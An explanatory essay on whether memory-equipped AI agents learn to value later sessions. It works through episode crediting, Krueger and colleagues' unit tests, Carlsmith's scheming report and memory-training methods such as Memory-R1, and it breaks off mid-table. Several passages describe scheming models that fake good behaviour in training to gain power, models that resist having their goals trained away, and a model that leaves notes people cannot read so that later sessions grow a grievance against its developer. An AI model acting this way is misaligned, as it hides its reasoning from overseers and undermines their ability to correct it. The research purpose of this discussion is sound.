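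A system with a memory store has an incentive to write useful notes, because they improve later sessions. The existence of this incentive doesn't establish that the model will act on it, which depends on how its developers trained it.

Under this definition, an agent has "pursued" an incentive if it performs the rewarding behaviour, whatever its motive. An agent that writes notes only because its instructions tell it to therefore counts, even if no later gain ever influenced its training. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur incidentally. An agent may also fail to write useful notes because it had too little capacity or training, or because it was unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore test learners in very simple environments, where they can be confident that a learner will act on any incentive revealed to it.

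### Two kinds of episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. The intuitive episode is a unit such as a single conversation, which designers pick because it seems natural to reward. The incentivized episode is the period over which the consequences of a model's actions affect its training updates. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because nothing that happens after July can affect an update.

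Calling a session an episode does not show that training ignores what happens after it. People often assume that this intuitive episode is also the incentivized episode, the period over which training teaches the system to optimize, because designers tend to reset the environment between intuitive episodes. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself today or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the designers call each day an episode but training still teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

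A memory write is a less dramatic version of this choice. The agent spends effort today, and a later session gets the benefit.

### Two sessions and one note

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1.0 in session one, or 0.9 if it spends some of its time writing a note. In session two, it earns 0.8 if it finds the note and 0.5 if it doesn't. Writing the note raises the total reward for both sessions from 1.5 to 1.7, so there is an incentive to write it.

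Let $p$ be the probability that the agent writes the note. The expected reward in session one is

$$J_1(p) = 0.9p + 1.0(1-p) = 1 - 0.1p$$

and in session two it is

$$J_2(p) = 0.8p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.3p$$

A policy gradient is a training method that shifts the weights in the direction that increases the expected reward credited to the model's actions. If the designers treat each session as its own episode, they credit the decision to write only with session one's reward. The gradient in $p$ is then

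$$\frac{dJ_1}{dp} = -0.1$$

so training makes writing rarer, although the note would more than pay for itself.

If the designers instead treat both sessions as one episode, they also credit the decision with session two's reward, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big(J_1 + \gamma J_2\big) = -0.1 + 0.3\gamma$$

This is positive when $\gamma$ is greater than one third.

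| Discount on session two's reward | Gradient in *p* | Effect of training on writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (session two not credited) | −0.10 | Rarer |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | Rarer |
| 1/3 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | +0.17 | More common |
| 1 (no discount) | +0.20 | More common |

The memory store, the notes and the model are the same in every row. Only the crediting rule differs, and it determines whether the agent learns to write. If the same note helped equally in every later session, and all those sessions belonged to one episode, the threshold would fall from a third to a quarter.

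Joining sessions into one episode may not be enough to encourage writing when the discount applies to each step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps later is multiplied by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, which is just above the threshold. A reward 200 steps later is multiplied by about 0.13, so training would discourage writing. Discounting matters less when developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, because every action then receives the same credit and the bottom row of the table applies. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a single final reward as standard practice for language models.

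The essay also proposes defining an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can then span several transcripts that feed into a single score, and one transcript can contain two episodes, for instance when the model does some work and then earns a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes. Finding out whether training rewards a memory write for its later effects therefore requires tracing which scores count toward the write's reward.

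### Does the agent's later success reinforce writing anyway?

Carlsmith considers the reply that training over many sessions should still strengthen whatever produced the notes, because sessions that begin with a good note earn more reward. He thinks this is wrong for at least some algorithms, on the advice of people who know more about reinforcement learning, but says he remains partly confused. In his scenario, an agent does not know whether it is in a good episode, and training reinforces actions in proportion to how far the reward exceeded expectations. When a session starts with a good note, the reward will tend to exceed expectations, so the update will strengthen whatever the agent did in that session, including any note it wrote.

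Working through the numbers resolves the worry for the basic policy gradient. Suppose that the agent can write another note in session two, which again lowers its reward by 0.1, and that it expected a reward of 0.6. If it began with a note, it gets 0.8 without writing and 0.7 with writing, which are 0.2 and 0.1 above expectations. Training reinforces both choices, but it reinforces not writing more. If it began without a note, it gets 0.5 without writing and 0.4 with writing, so training weakens both choices, but it weakens writing more. In both cases, the difference favors not writing by 0.1.

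The general reason is visible in the update rule:

$$\Delta\theta \propto G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here $G$ is the reward credited to action $a$, and the gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes $a$ more likely. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, the gradient term averages to zero over the agent's own choices. A good starting note adds the same 0.3 to $G$ whatever the agent does next, so on average it doesn't affect the choice. The note improves session two without reinforcing the decision in session one that produced it.

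The reward in session two does train the agent to use notes it finds. A model trained on single sessions that start with notes already in place could therefore become very good at reading its memory without any training in writing it.

This result applies to the basic policy gradient with a separate reward for each session. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that other methods can favour later rewards even when the designers set the discount factor to zero.

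### Writes that cost nothing

The example assumes that a note costs something in session one. Often it costs nearly nothing, because the task is finished and no score depends on the few extra lines. With a cost of zero, the gradient from session one is

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dp} = 0$$

Single-session training then doesn't push the agent towards or away from writing. With a penalty of 0.001, the gradient is a hundredth as large as in the example, and random variation between training runs could easily hide it.

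Other influences determine whether the model writes notes. Its pretraining text contains many handovers, diaries and to-do lists that people wrote for later readers. Because the same weights govern note-writing and other behaviour, rewards for thorough summaries may make thorough notes more likely. Many developers also instruct the model to keep notes, as Anthropic does through its memory tool. If training rewards the model for following instructions, writing the note brings a net gain in reward within the first session.

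A memory write that doesn't lower present reward is therefore little evidence of whether an agent looks ahead. Myopic training also doesn't remove longer-term aims that leave the reward unchanged. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. Its learned goal might be to get coins within ten minutes, or to get as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, and since no update depends on anything after the ten minutes, training wouldn't correct the longer-term one. He compares this with evolution, which cannot have selected people for what happens in a trillion years, although some people care about it.

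*Non-myopia stories*, a post on how long-term aims might arise, argues that myopic training selects against behaviour that gives up short-term reward, but only while training continues. Once training ends, nothing modifies the model, so an agent that starts writing notes for its successors during deployment, even ones that hurt its performance in the current session, will keep doing so until someone changes its instructions, memory store or weights.

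### Can a short episode train a long-term aim?

A reader's comment on Carlsmith's section argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith defines it as the period beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The commenter replies that the only period known by definition to fit this description is the whole of training. Designers know which events cause the updates, but they can't infer from the definition what the updates will teach the model to care about. The commenter suggests the term "incentivizing episode" because it names the source of the pressure rather than its target.

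The commenter imagines a designer who deliberately rewards a model for caring about what happens after some time $t$. The designer might reward behaviour that suggests this concern or, with good enough tools for reading the model's internal workings, the concern itself. Every reward arrives before $t$, but it would be odd to deny that the process directly pressures the model to care about what comes after $t$, since that is its purpose. The commenter concludes that what matters is how reliably a long-term aim goes together with high reward, not whether the connection is direct. For example, keeping $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, even if one only ever adjusts $x$.

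The two-session example can show the same thing. Suppose a human grader reads the memory file at the end of session one and adds 0.15 to the reward for a note that looks useful. With that bonus, writing earns 1.05 and not writing earns 1.0, so the gradient is +0.05 and the agent learns to write. No update depends on how session two goes. The agent might learn to write notes that please the grader, or it might learn to care whether its notes help. If the grader is good at spotting useful notes, these two outcomes will be hard to tell apart.

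Carlsmith anticipates part of this. He describes a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit, and accepts that the model might earn the most reward by pursuing long-term profit. In such cases, he writes, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the training updates do not causally depend on the later consequences, and he invites others to define the idea more precisely. Nobody had replied to the comment by September 2025.

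The objection shows that the definition alone doesn't establish which aims a model is likely to have. Carlsmith's report gives the definition as a reason not to expect long-term aims to arise on their own, and the grader example shows how they could. The objection doesn't affect the gradients in the table, which describe how session two's rewards feed into the updates. Anyone with access to the training code can check this. If those rewards had no influence on the weights, then session two's results did not teach the agent to write to its memory, though something else might have.

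### Effects, training, planning and valuing

Asking whether a system with memory is non-myopic conflates four properties. The table shows how each applies to the booking website agent and its note about payment tests.

| Property | What it would mean for the agent | How an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Its outputs have later effects | The note changes how session two runs the tests | Delete the note and see whether session two goes differently |
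| Its developers trained it on later effects | Results from sessions like session two changed the weights that produce such notes | Trace which rewards reached which outputs during training |
| It plans for later effects | It works out what session two will need and words the note accordingly | Tell it that nobody will read the file and see whether the note changes |
| It values later effects | It gives up part of today's result for session two, although its instructions put today first | Offer that trade where no instruction or reward favours it |

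A system can have later effects without any of the other properties, as with the script that copies the last line of each answer. It can also be trained on its later effects without planning. If training across sessions has reinforced recording a command after every failed test, the agent may record the command without considering who will read it. Redwood Research notes that even a system that behaves as if it wants reward does not have to reason about reward each time it acts.

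Agents with memory probably most often plan for the future without valuing later rewards. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls a model cognitively myopic if it does not consider the future at all, and value myopic if it places no value on later rewards. A model predicting the next move in a record of a chess game may have to consider replies several moves ahead, but it gains nothing from either player's victory. Similarly, an agent told to leave helpful notes may consider the next session carefully to do today's job well. Such an agent isn't cognitively myopic but could be value myopic.

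Finally, a system might value later effects even though no later effect ever shaped its weights, like the model that wants gold coins over all time. The same post warns that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model.

Writing its own memory does not make a system aim at later sessions. A functioning memory store guarantees only that outputs have later effects. A system that reads its own notes is non-myopic by construction if the term means only that its sessions are no longer independent. But the presence of a store doesn't establish whether the developers rewarded later effects or whether the model would give up anything to bring them about. A model that writes good notes probably does plan for their reader, but that planning comes from its abilities and instructions, and the model would plan just as well when writing a handover for a human colleague.

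Valuing is the hardest property to check. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper on hidden incentives, points out that the paper's tests evaluate learning algorithms, not finished models. To apply them to a language model, a tester has to convey the goal. If the prompt states the goal, the results are hard to interpret because they may depend on the wording. The post instead suggests training the model further in the test environment, with rewards for the present step only, and checking whether it still sacrifices present reward for later reward. Even then, the model might do so because it is imitating the forward-looking people in its training text. A commenter on the post thinks there may be no way yet to tell such imitation from the model's own behaviour.

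### Aims that accumulate in the store

The argument for "no" concerns what training puts into the weights, but a frozen model's behavior can also change after training, through its memory store. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a language model with memory will accumulate beliefs as it works, and that some of them could in effect change its goals. Most would be harmless, such as a belief about where to file a report. Others, such as the belief that AI agents are a kind of person, might change how the model applies the values it already has.

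Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) explains why long-term aims in particular might accumulate. Suppose a model behaves differently from one session to the next, and in a few sessions it forms an aim that reaches beyond the session. It then has a reason to pass that aim on, because later sessions that share it would help to achieve it, whereas it has no reason to pass on short-term aims. Long-term aims are therefore the most likely to be stored, even if they are rare at first, and later sessions that read them may write them down again.

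The essay's example is a model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it acts on the objection only within the session, but once in a while it leaves a prominent note, in a form people cannot read, to make later sessions share the concern. Over many sessions, the concern could grow strong enough to motivate serious action against the developer.

This process needs no reward and no change to the weights, but it does require that some sessions already have a long-term aim, that the model can write such notes without someone removing them, and that later sessions adopt what they read. The essay calls the risk speculative and reports no clear example. It adds that developers may already block the unintentional version, because notes that distort later work tend to be noticeable.

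## When does training that rewards one session at a time still favour later ones?

Rewarding each session separately stops the basic policy gradient from favouring a note that lowers the current session's reward, as the two-session example showed. But the gradient is rarely the only influence on a model. If a developer trains several versions and keeps the best scorer, each version's earlier sessions have affected its score, so this selection can favour notes that the gradient discourages. Some learning algorithms also fail to separate the reward an action earned from the reward an earlier action made possible. Krueger and colleagues ran the founding experiments on both effects, using learners simple enough to check by hand.

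### Inputs that a learner changes for itself

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Snow shifts the inputs of a crash predictor trained on summer data, but the predictor did not cause that shift. A news recommender does cause a shift when it drives away hard-to-predict readers. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. They are routine in a system with a memory store, because its outputs become its later inputs.

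The worry is that a learner will improve its score by exploiting a shift its designers never meant it to use. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which algorithms do this. Each is a tiny problem with an intended and an unintended way to improve, and a learner fails if it takes the unintended one.

In the supervised test, a learner with no input predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes $\sigma^2$, the first number's variance, from the loss one step later. This lowers the total loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, but only a learner that takes the next step into account would favour it.

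The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent is meant to maximise only the present reward and defect every time, and it fails if it mostly cooperates.

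Suppose an agent cooperates with a fixed probability $p$. Its long-run average reward is

$$J(p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which rises with $p$. A training process that credits only the present reward sees a slope of −½ instead, for the same reason as in the two-session example. Which slope matters depends on whether anything in the training process responds to long-run averages.

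### Copying the best of many learners

Ordinary gradient training passed both tests. With the basic policy gradient, cooperation almost never took hold.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Gradient updates form an inner loop and this copying forms an outer loop. The outer loop used the same measure of performance as before, taken only at the last step of each interval, yet with large populations the learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

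When the interval is longer than one step, a learner's reward on the last step depends partly on what it did on the step before, as $J(p)$ shows. Cooperative learners therefore tend to rank higher, and the outer loop copies them.

Population-based training also failed when $T$ was 1, where the ranking sees a single reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting, with no gradient training in between. They describe two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats. Applying their reward table and copying rule for longer gives a more definite result (D is defect and C is cooperate):

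| Round | Actions of learners 1 to 5 | Rewards | Copying step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D C C C C | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Learner 1 overwrites learner 2 |
| 2 | D D C C C | −½, ½, 0, 0, 0 | Learner 2 overwrites learner 1, no change |
| 3 | D D C C C | −½, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 1 |
| 4 | C D C C C | −1, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 1, no change |
| 5 | C D C C C | 0, −½, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator overwrites learner 2 |

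From round 6 everyone cooperates again. A defector gains once, but its defection leaves it with a bad history, so its rank drops and a cooperator replaces it. The rule preserves whichever action is already common. A lone cooperator among four defectors would score −1 while the defectors scored −½, and would be replaced at once. In the experiments the learners started with random policies, about half of them leaning towards cooperation, so the outer loop had cooperators to preserve.

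Krueger and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms. The outer loop may optimise over a longer period than the inner loop, or it may pick up the correlation between a learner's present policy and the situation its past policy left behind. To test the first, they replaced the copying with a policy gradient on the total reward over the last $T$ steps, and non-myopic behaviour appeared only when $T$ was above 1. To test the second, they used an algorithm with no outer loop.

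### Q-learning and its own habits

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. When future reward has no weight, the estimate in this test is the average reward the agent has received when taking that action. If the agent's previous action had been to cooperate half the time and to defect half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect.

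An agent's previous action is not independent of its present one, though. An agent in a run of cooperation nearly always cooperated on the previous step too, so most of its experience of cooperating comes from rounds in which it had a favourable history. Let $q$ be the share of its cooperative moves that followed cooperation, and $r$ the share of its defections that followed cooperation. From the reward table, the two estimates are

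$$Q(C) = q - 1, \qquad Q(D) = r - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and they are equal when $q - r = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Krueger and colleagues ran 30 agents that chose actions at random 10% of the time. Ten of them ended up cooperating on around 80% to 90% of steps, and their estimates for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. That value implies $q = 0.93$ and $r = 0.43$. Since an agent has to switch from C to D as often as it switches back, these shares imply that it cooperates on about 86% of steps, which fits the observed rates. The other 20 agents always defected apart from random moves, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

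The balance in the ten failures is self-sustaining. An occasional defection after cooperating earns ½, which raises the agent's estimate for defecting. If that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the agent starts defecting regularly. But every defection after the first earns −½, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

This failure appeared only when Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. With it, the cooperation did not fade, even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. Carlsmith takes the result as a reason to run experiments on a training process as well as study its details.

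This kind of confusion may be less likely with a memory store, because the model reads the note. A learner that estimates reward separately for sessions with and without a note finds that writing a new note lowers the current session's reward in both cases. The confusion can return if the learner combines the two kinds of session.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They train $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If $N$ is larger than $T$, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next ranks the population. Cooperating still lowers a learner's reward by ½, but the benefit of 1 now goes to a competitor.

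In the example with five learners, swapping reverses the outcome. While cooperators remain common, a lone defector keeps arriving in copies where another learner has just cooperated, so it earns ½ each round. The cooperator that follows it into a copy earns −1. The defector therefore stays at the top of the ranking, and its policy spreads.

Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary gradient training, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

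It worked much less well in their simulated news recommender, which has ten user types and ten article types. Showing a user an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic, and users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Over 20 trials with 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed the audience and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single user type.

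Users in the simulation drift whatever the algorithm, but the outer loop speeds up the drift. This happened only with strong learners, and below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The pattern also required a roughly even initial mix of users and an audience that changes faster than its interests do. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude model of reality, so it shows how such a problem could arise in a recommender but doesn't estimate how large it would be.

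Context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the drift under population-based training, and without it mainly hampered learning. The likely cause, according to the paper, is that the copies diverge. Once one copy has an audience of sports fans and another an audience of political readers, the best recommendation for one audience is wrong for the other. Memory stores would present the same difficulty. Exchanging stores between model versions prevents a version's own notes from raising its ranking, but a note about one customer's website is of little use to a version that has just inherited another customer's project.

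### How strong is selection outside the unit tests?

Outer loops are common in machine learning, but they may be much weaker than gradient descent. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with training along the way, and the developer keeps the one that does best in the final game. This creates some selection for agents that can sacrifice earlier games to win the last one. Researchers who try many training methods and keep what works are also running an outer loop. Carlsmith considers that form of selection weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

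A rough calculation supports him for selection that happens once. Picking one version out of 1,000 supplies at most about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no choices. Population-based training differs because it selects repeatedly within a run and copies the weights as well as the settings. Its failures in the unit tests are therefore weak evidence about a company that compares four finished models before a release, and somewhat stronger evidence about a company that keeps replacing weaker versions with copies of stronger ones while leaving the memory stores in place.

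Selection can also act on the memory store. Suppose maintenance software keeps the entries that appeared in successful sessions and deletes the rest. An entry reading "Write down the working command before you finish" slightly slows a session that obeys it but helps later ones. If the software scores each entry over a month of sessions, this one may survive, even though every session would have scored higher by ignoring it. Redwood Research's general principle for AI motivations is that we should expect a model to have the patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. The principle also applies to entries, except that the weights never change.

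Waiting longer to measure results leaves time for fewer rounds of selection. Software that selects entries by a week's results can make 52 selections a year, while software that waits six months can make two. Strong selection for distant effects is therefore hard to produce, intentionally or not.

### Goals that short-range reward never penalises

A model could also develop goals that extend to later sessions without any outer loop, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that seeks gold coins over all time. The simplest of Carlsmith's several reasons to expect such goals is that goals do not have time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, without learning that the answer matters only during those five minutes.

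Models may also learn limits in units that don't correspond to calendar time, such as tokens, clicks or steps in a simulation. A model that has learned to finish within 100 clicks has learned no definite limit for a project that resumes next week. A model with a messy set of short-term habits might also reflect on them and conclude that it really wants long-term outcomes. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this possibility, since many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

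His main reason for doubt is that training penalises a long-range goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century, it would score badly and training would weaken the tendency. Training makes notes that reduce reward rarer in the same way, but it does not penalise notes that leave reward unchanged. How likely such goals are to survive therefore depends on how often training forces a choice between reward now and results later.

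Developers can force that choice deliberately. Carlsmith suggests offering a model the chance to give up coins in this episode for more coins later, and training against it when it accepts. He thinks this is promising before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand could refuse the offer to keep its goal from being trained away, so its refusal would be weak evidence that it doesn't value later coins.

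Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen a model's goals because longer-term goals earn more reward. A model with a slightly wrong short-term goal loses reward by pursuing it. If the goal extended far enough into the future, the model would have a reason to behave well in training so that it could pursue the goal later, and its reward would rise. But gradient descent can find that solution only through small changes that each improve the reward, and making a model's curiosity slightly more long-term, for example, may not improve it at all. Carlsmith therefore doubts this route, but he does not rule it out because it is hard to have reliable intuitions about which paths exist among billions of weights.

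Episode length has a less direct effect. Carlsmith argues that month-long episodes put no more direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future than five-minute ones do. He still suspects that they make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about long-run consequences, though he describes part of this as a hazy intuition. Rewarding a model now for results that a grader expects later carries a further risk. The grader may be able to tell that a plan will make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also do a lot of harm, so the training can't distinguish a goal that includes avoiding the harm from one that doesn't. *MemBuilder* (2026), a method for training models to build memories, relies on this kind of prediction when it scores each session's notes immediately using made-up questions.

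These are arguments about what training could produce. The unit tests give direct evidence for the effect of outer loops, but no experiment as direct supports the claim that short-range reward can produce long-range goals.

### A unit test for a memory store

No language-model versions of Krueger and colleagues' tests appear to have been published by October 2026. The closest measurements are of reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as a model conditioning its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking involves later sessions only when the model uses the grader's approval to protect some other objective, such as gaining influence later, rather than valuing approval for its own sake.

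*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes training a model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about what graders want, then checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The results so far fit both kinds of reward-seeking. To tell the two kinds apart, the post proposes changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals.

A test for a memory store can be more direct. In a hypothetical design, one model, with the same weights throughout, works through a series of sessions on similar tasks. In each session, it can use some of its limited tool calls to write a note that only the next session can read. As in the two-session example, each session earns 0.5, plus 0.3 if it finds a note and minus 0.1 if it writes one. The designers credit each session with its own reward and do not tell the model to write notes, since rewarding it for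 following that instruction would spoil the test.

A model that always writes settles at 0.7 per session and a model that never writes earns 0.5. Writing nonetheless lowers the reward of the session that does it, so the structure matches the prisoner's dilemma. The expected result depends on the training process:

| Training process | What it compares | Expected effect on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, credited per session | Writing and not writing from the same starting store | Rarer (a slope of −0.1) |
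| Average reward per action, ignoring whether a note was present | All sessions that wrote and all that did not | More common only if writing sessions began with a note over 33 percentage points more often |
| Ranking of model versions that each keep their own store for many sessions | 0.7 against 0.5 | More common |
| The same ranking, with stores swapped between versions every session | Versions that start with notes left by others | Rarer |

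The test needs a control in which note-writing should increase, to show that the model can learn to write notes. Crediting note-writing with the reward from both sessions would provide one. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains models in a similar way, giving each memory session the average score of the sessions that answer questions from its notes. The designers should also measure how often the model writes notes before training and judge the change from that rate, since pretraining may already have left a habit.

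A final variant removes the penalty for writing a note, so that per-session reward neither encourages nor discourages it, and repeats the run with a store that the model knows the software will erase. If the model writes notes out of a habit left by pretraining, it should keep writing them, but if it writes them for the sake of the next session, it should stop.

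## How are models trained to write memories that help in later sessions?

Instead of relying only on habits from pretraining, developers can train a model to write useful notes by crediting each memory write for later outcomes, such as a correct answer several sessions later. In the two-session example, this means adding session two's reward to the credit for the note. The hard part is working out how much credit each write deserves.

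### Memory writing as a decision problem

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe memory management as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the agent reads an observation and its memory store, then chooses an action. Besides its ordinary task actions, it can add an entry, update one, delete one or retrieve one. Some systems also let it do nothing, which is often right because much of a conversation isn't worth storing. Training maximises the expected return:

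$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The state $s_t$ combines the observation, the store and the task, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The sum includes rewards from later sessions only if the episode continues into those sessions.

### Memory-R1

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, divide the work between two models, a memory manager that writes and an answering agent that reads. The system works in four steps:

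1. A language model extracts facts worth remembering from the latest turn of a conversation.
2. The software retrieves related entries from the store.
3. The memory manager reads the facts and the entries, then chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing, and writes any new text.
4. When a question arrives, the software retrieves 60 entries, and the answering agent picks out the relevant ones and answers.

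In one example, a man named Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy and later a second named Scout. An untrained memory manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted the entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the old entry to include both dogs, so the system could answer a question about how many he had.

Nobody labels the right operation. The reward is an exact match between the system's answer and a reference answer:

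$$R = \mathrm{EM}(y_{\text{pred}}, y_{\text{gold}})$$

The reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The researchers freeze the answering agent while they train the manager, so a higher reward has to come from better memory. They then freeze the manager and train the answering agent with the same reward.

They tried two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces actions that do better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

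$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The training data came from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people that can run to 35 sessions. The researchers divided the benchmark in the ratio 1:1:8, which gave 152 questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. The 152 training questions probably all come from a single conversation, because a follow-up project that used a 2:1:7 ratio trained on two conversations.

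The table shows two of their measures on the test questions. F1 is the word overlap between the answer and the reference, and the judge score is the percentage of answers that another language model marks correct. Mem0 is an existing memory system that relies on instructions alone.

| Method | F1, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B | F1, Qwen-2.5-7B | Judge, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.41 | 45.68 | 30.61 | 53.30 |
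| Trained to copy GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 | 39.51 | 61.13 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.05 | 57.54 | 41.72 | 59.53 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 | 43.14 | 61.51 |

On LLaMA, the GRPO version's F1 was 14.6 points (48%) higher than Mem0's. Training the model to copy GPT-5's behaviour on the same data, without any reinforcement learning, gained 12.4 of those points, and the PPO version did slightly worse than copying. On Qwen, the judge scores for GRPO and copying were nearly equal.

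Much of the improvement also came from better reading. Training the answering agent with GRPO raised the judge score from 47.82 to 62.74. Reading and managing memory depend on each other, since training the answering agent added 15.76 points when GPT-4o-mini managed the memory but only 5.05 when an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model did.

The exact-match reward favours short answers, which makes F1 hard to interpret. When the researchers rewarded the answering agent with the judge's verdict instead, the judge score rose from 57.54 to 63.58 but F1 fell from 41.05 to 33.69, because the agent gave long explanations where "Yes" would do. GRPO training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 from 29.36 to 41.31, but its judge score fell slightly, from 58.38 to 57.46, so some of the F1 gain probably comes from shorter answers. The judge scores of the 3-billion and 14-billion versions rose by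 about 17 and 13 points.

The training also helped on conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark not used in training, where the LLaMA system's judge score rose from 44.2 to 55.4.

### Mem-α

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, use a larger memory with three parts: a summary of at most 512 tokens that is always in the context, a list of facts and a list of dated events. The model reads a history in chunks and can make several writes after each. At the end, a fixed search method and a frozen model answer questions from the finished store. The reward for the writes at step $t$ is

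$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + w_3 r_3 + w_4 r_{4,t}$$

where $r_1$ is the accuracy of the answers, $r_{2,t}$ is the share of writes that the software could execute, $r_3$ rewards a store that is small relative to the history, and $r_{4,t}$ is the share of writes that another model, Qwen3-32B, judges valid. The developers tune the weights $w_3$ and $w_4$.

The paper reports that a model trained on histories of up to 30,000 tokens also worked on histories of more than 400,000. But the researchers did not train it to handle conflicting information, because the available datasets were mostly synthetic. A model that keeps memories for a long time needs this skill, because new information can contradict old memories when a user moves house or changes jobs.

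Every write in an attempt gets the same credit for accuracy, and only the format and validity scores differ. The accuracy credit therefore doesn't distinguish the write that made a correct answer possible from the others.

### Why a final score teaches so little

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent, describes several weaknesses of training on a final score. A long history may contain hundreds of useful facts but come with only a few questions, so most writes are never tested. When a bad write ruins the answer, the good writes get the same low score. And if every attempt in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no difference to learn from.

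A hypothetical example shows all three. In session one, a user says her flight to Rome is on 14 May. In session two, she says her sister Ana has moved from Porto to Lisbon. In session three, she says Ana now works at a museum. In session 20 she asks, "Where did Ana live before Lisbon?" The reference answer is "Porto". The training algorithm samples four attempts:

| Attempt | Session one | Session two | Session three | Answer | Score |
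|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stores the trip and its date | Stores "Ana lives in Lisbon" | Adds the job | "Unknown" | 0 |
| B | Stores the trip without the date | Stores both cities | Replaces the entry with "Ana works at a museum in Lisbon" | "Unknown" | 0 |
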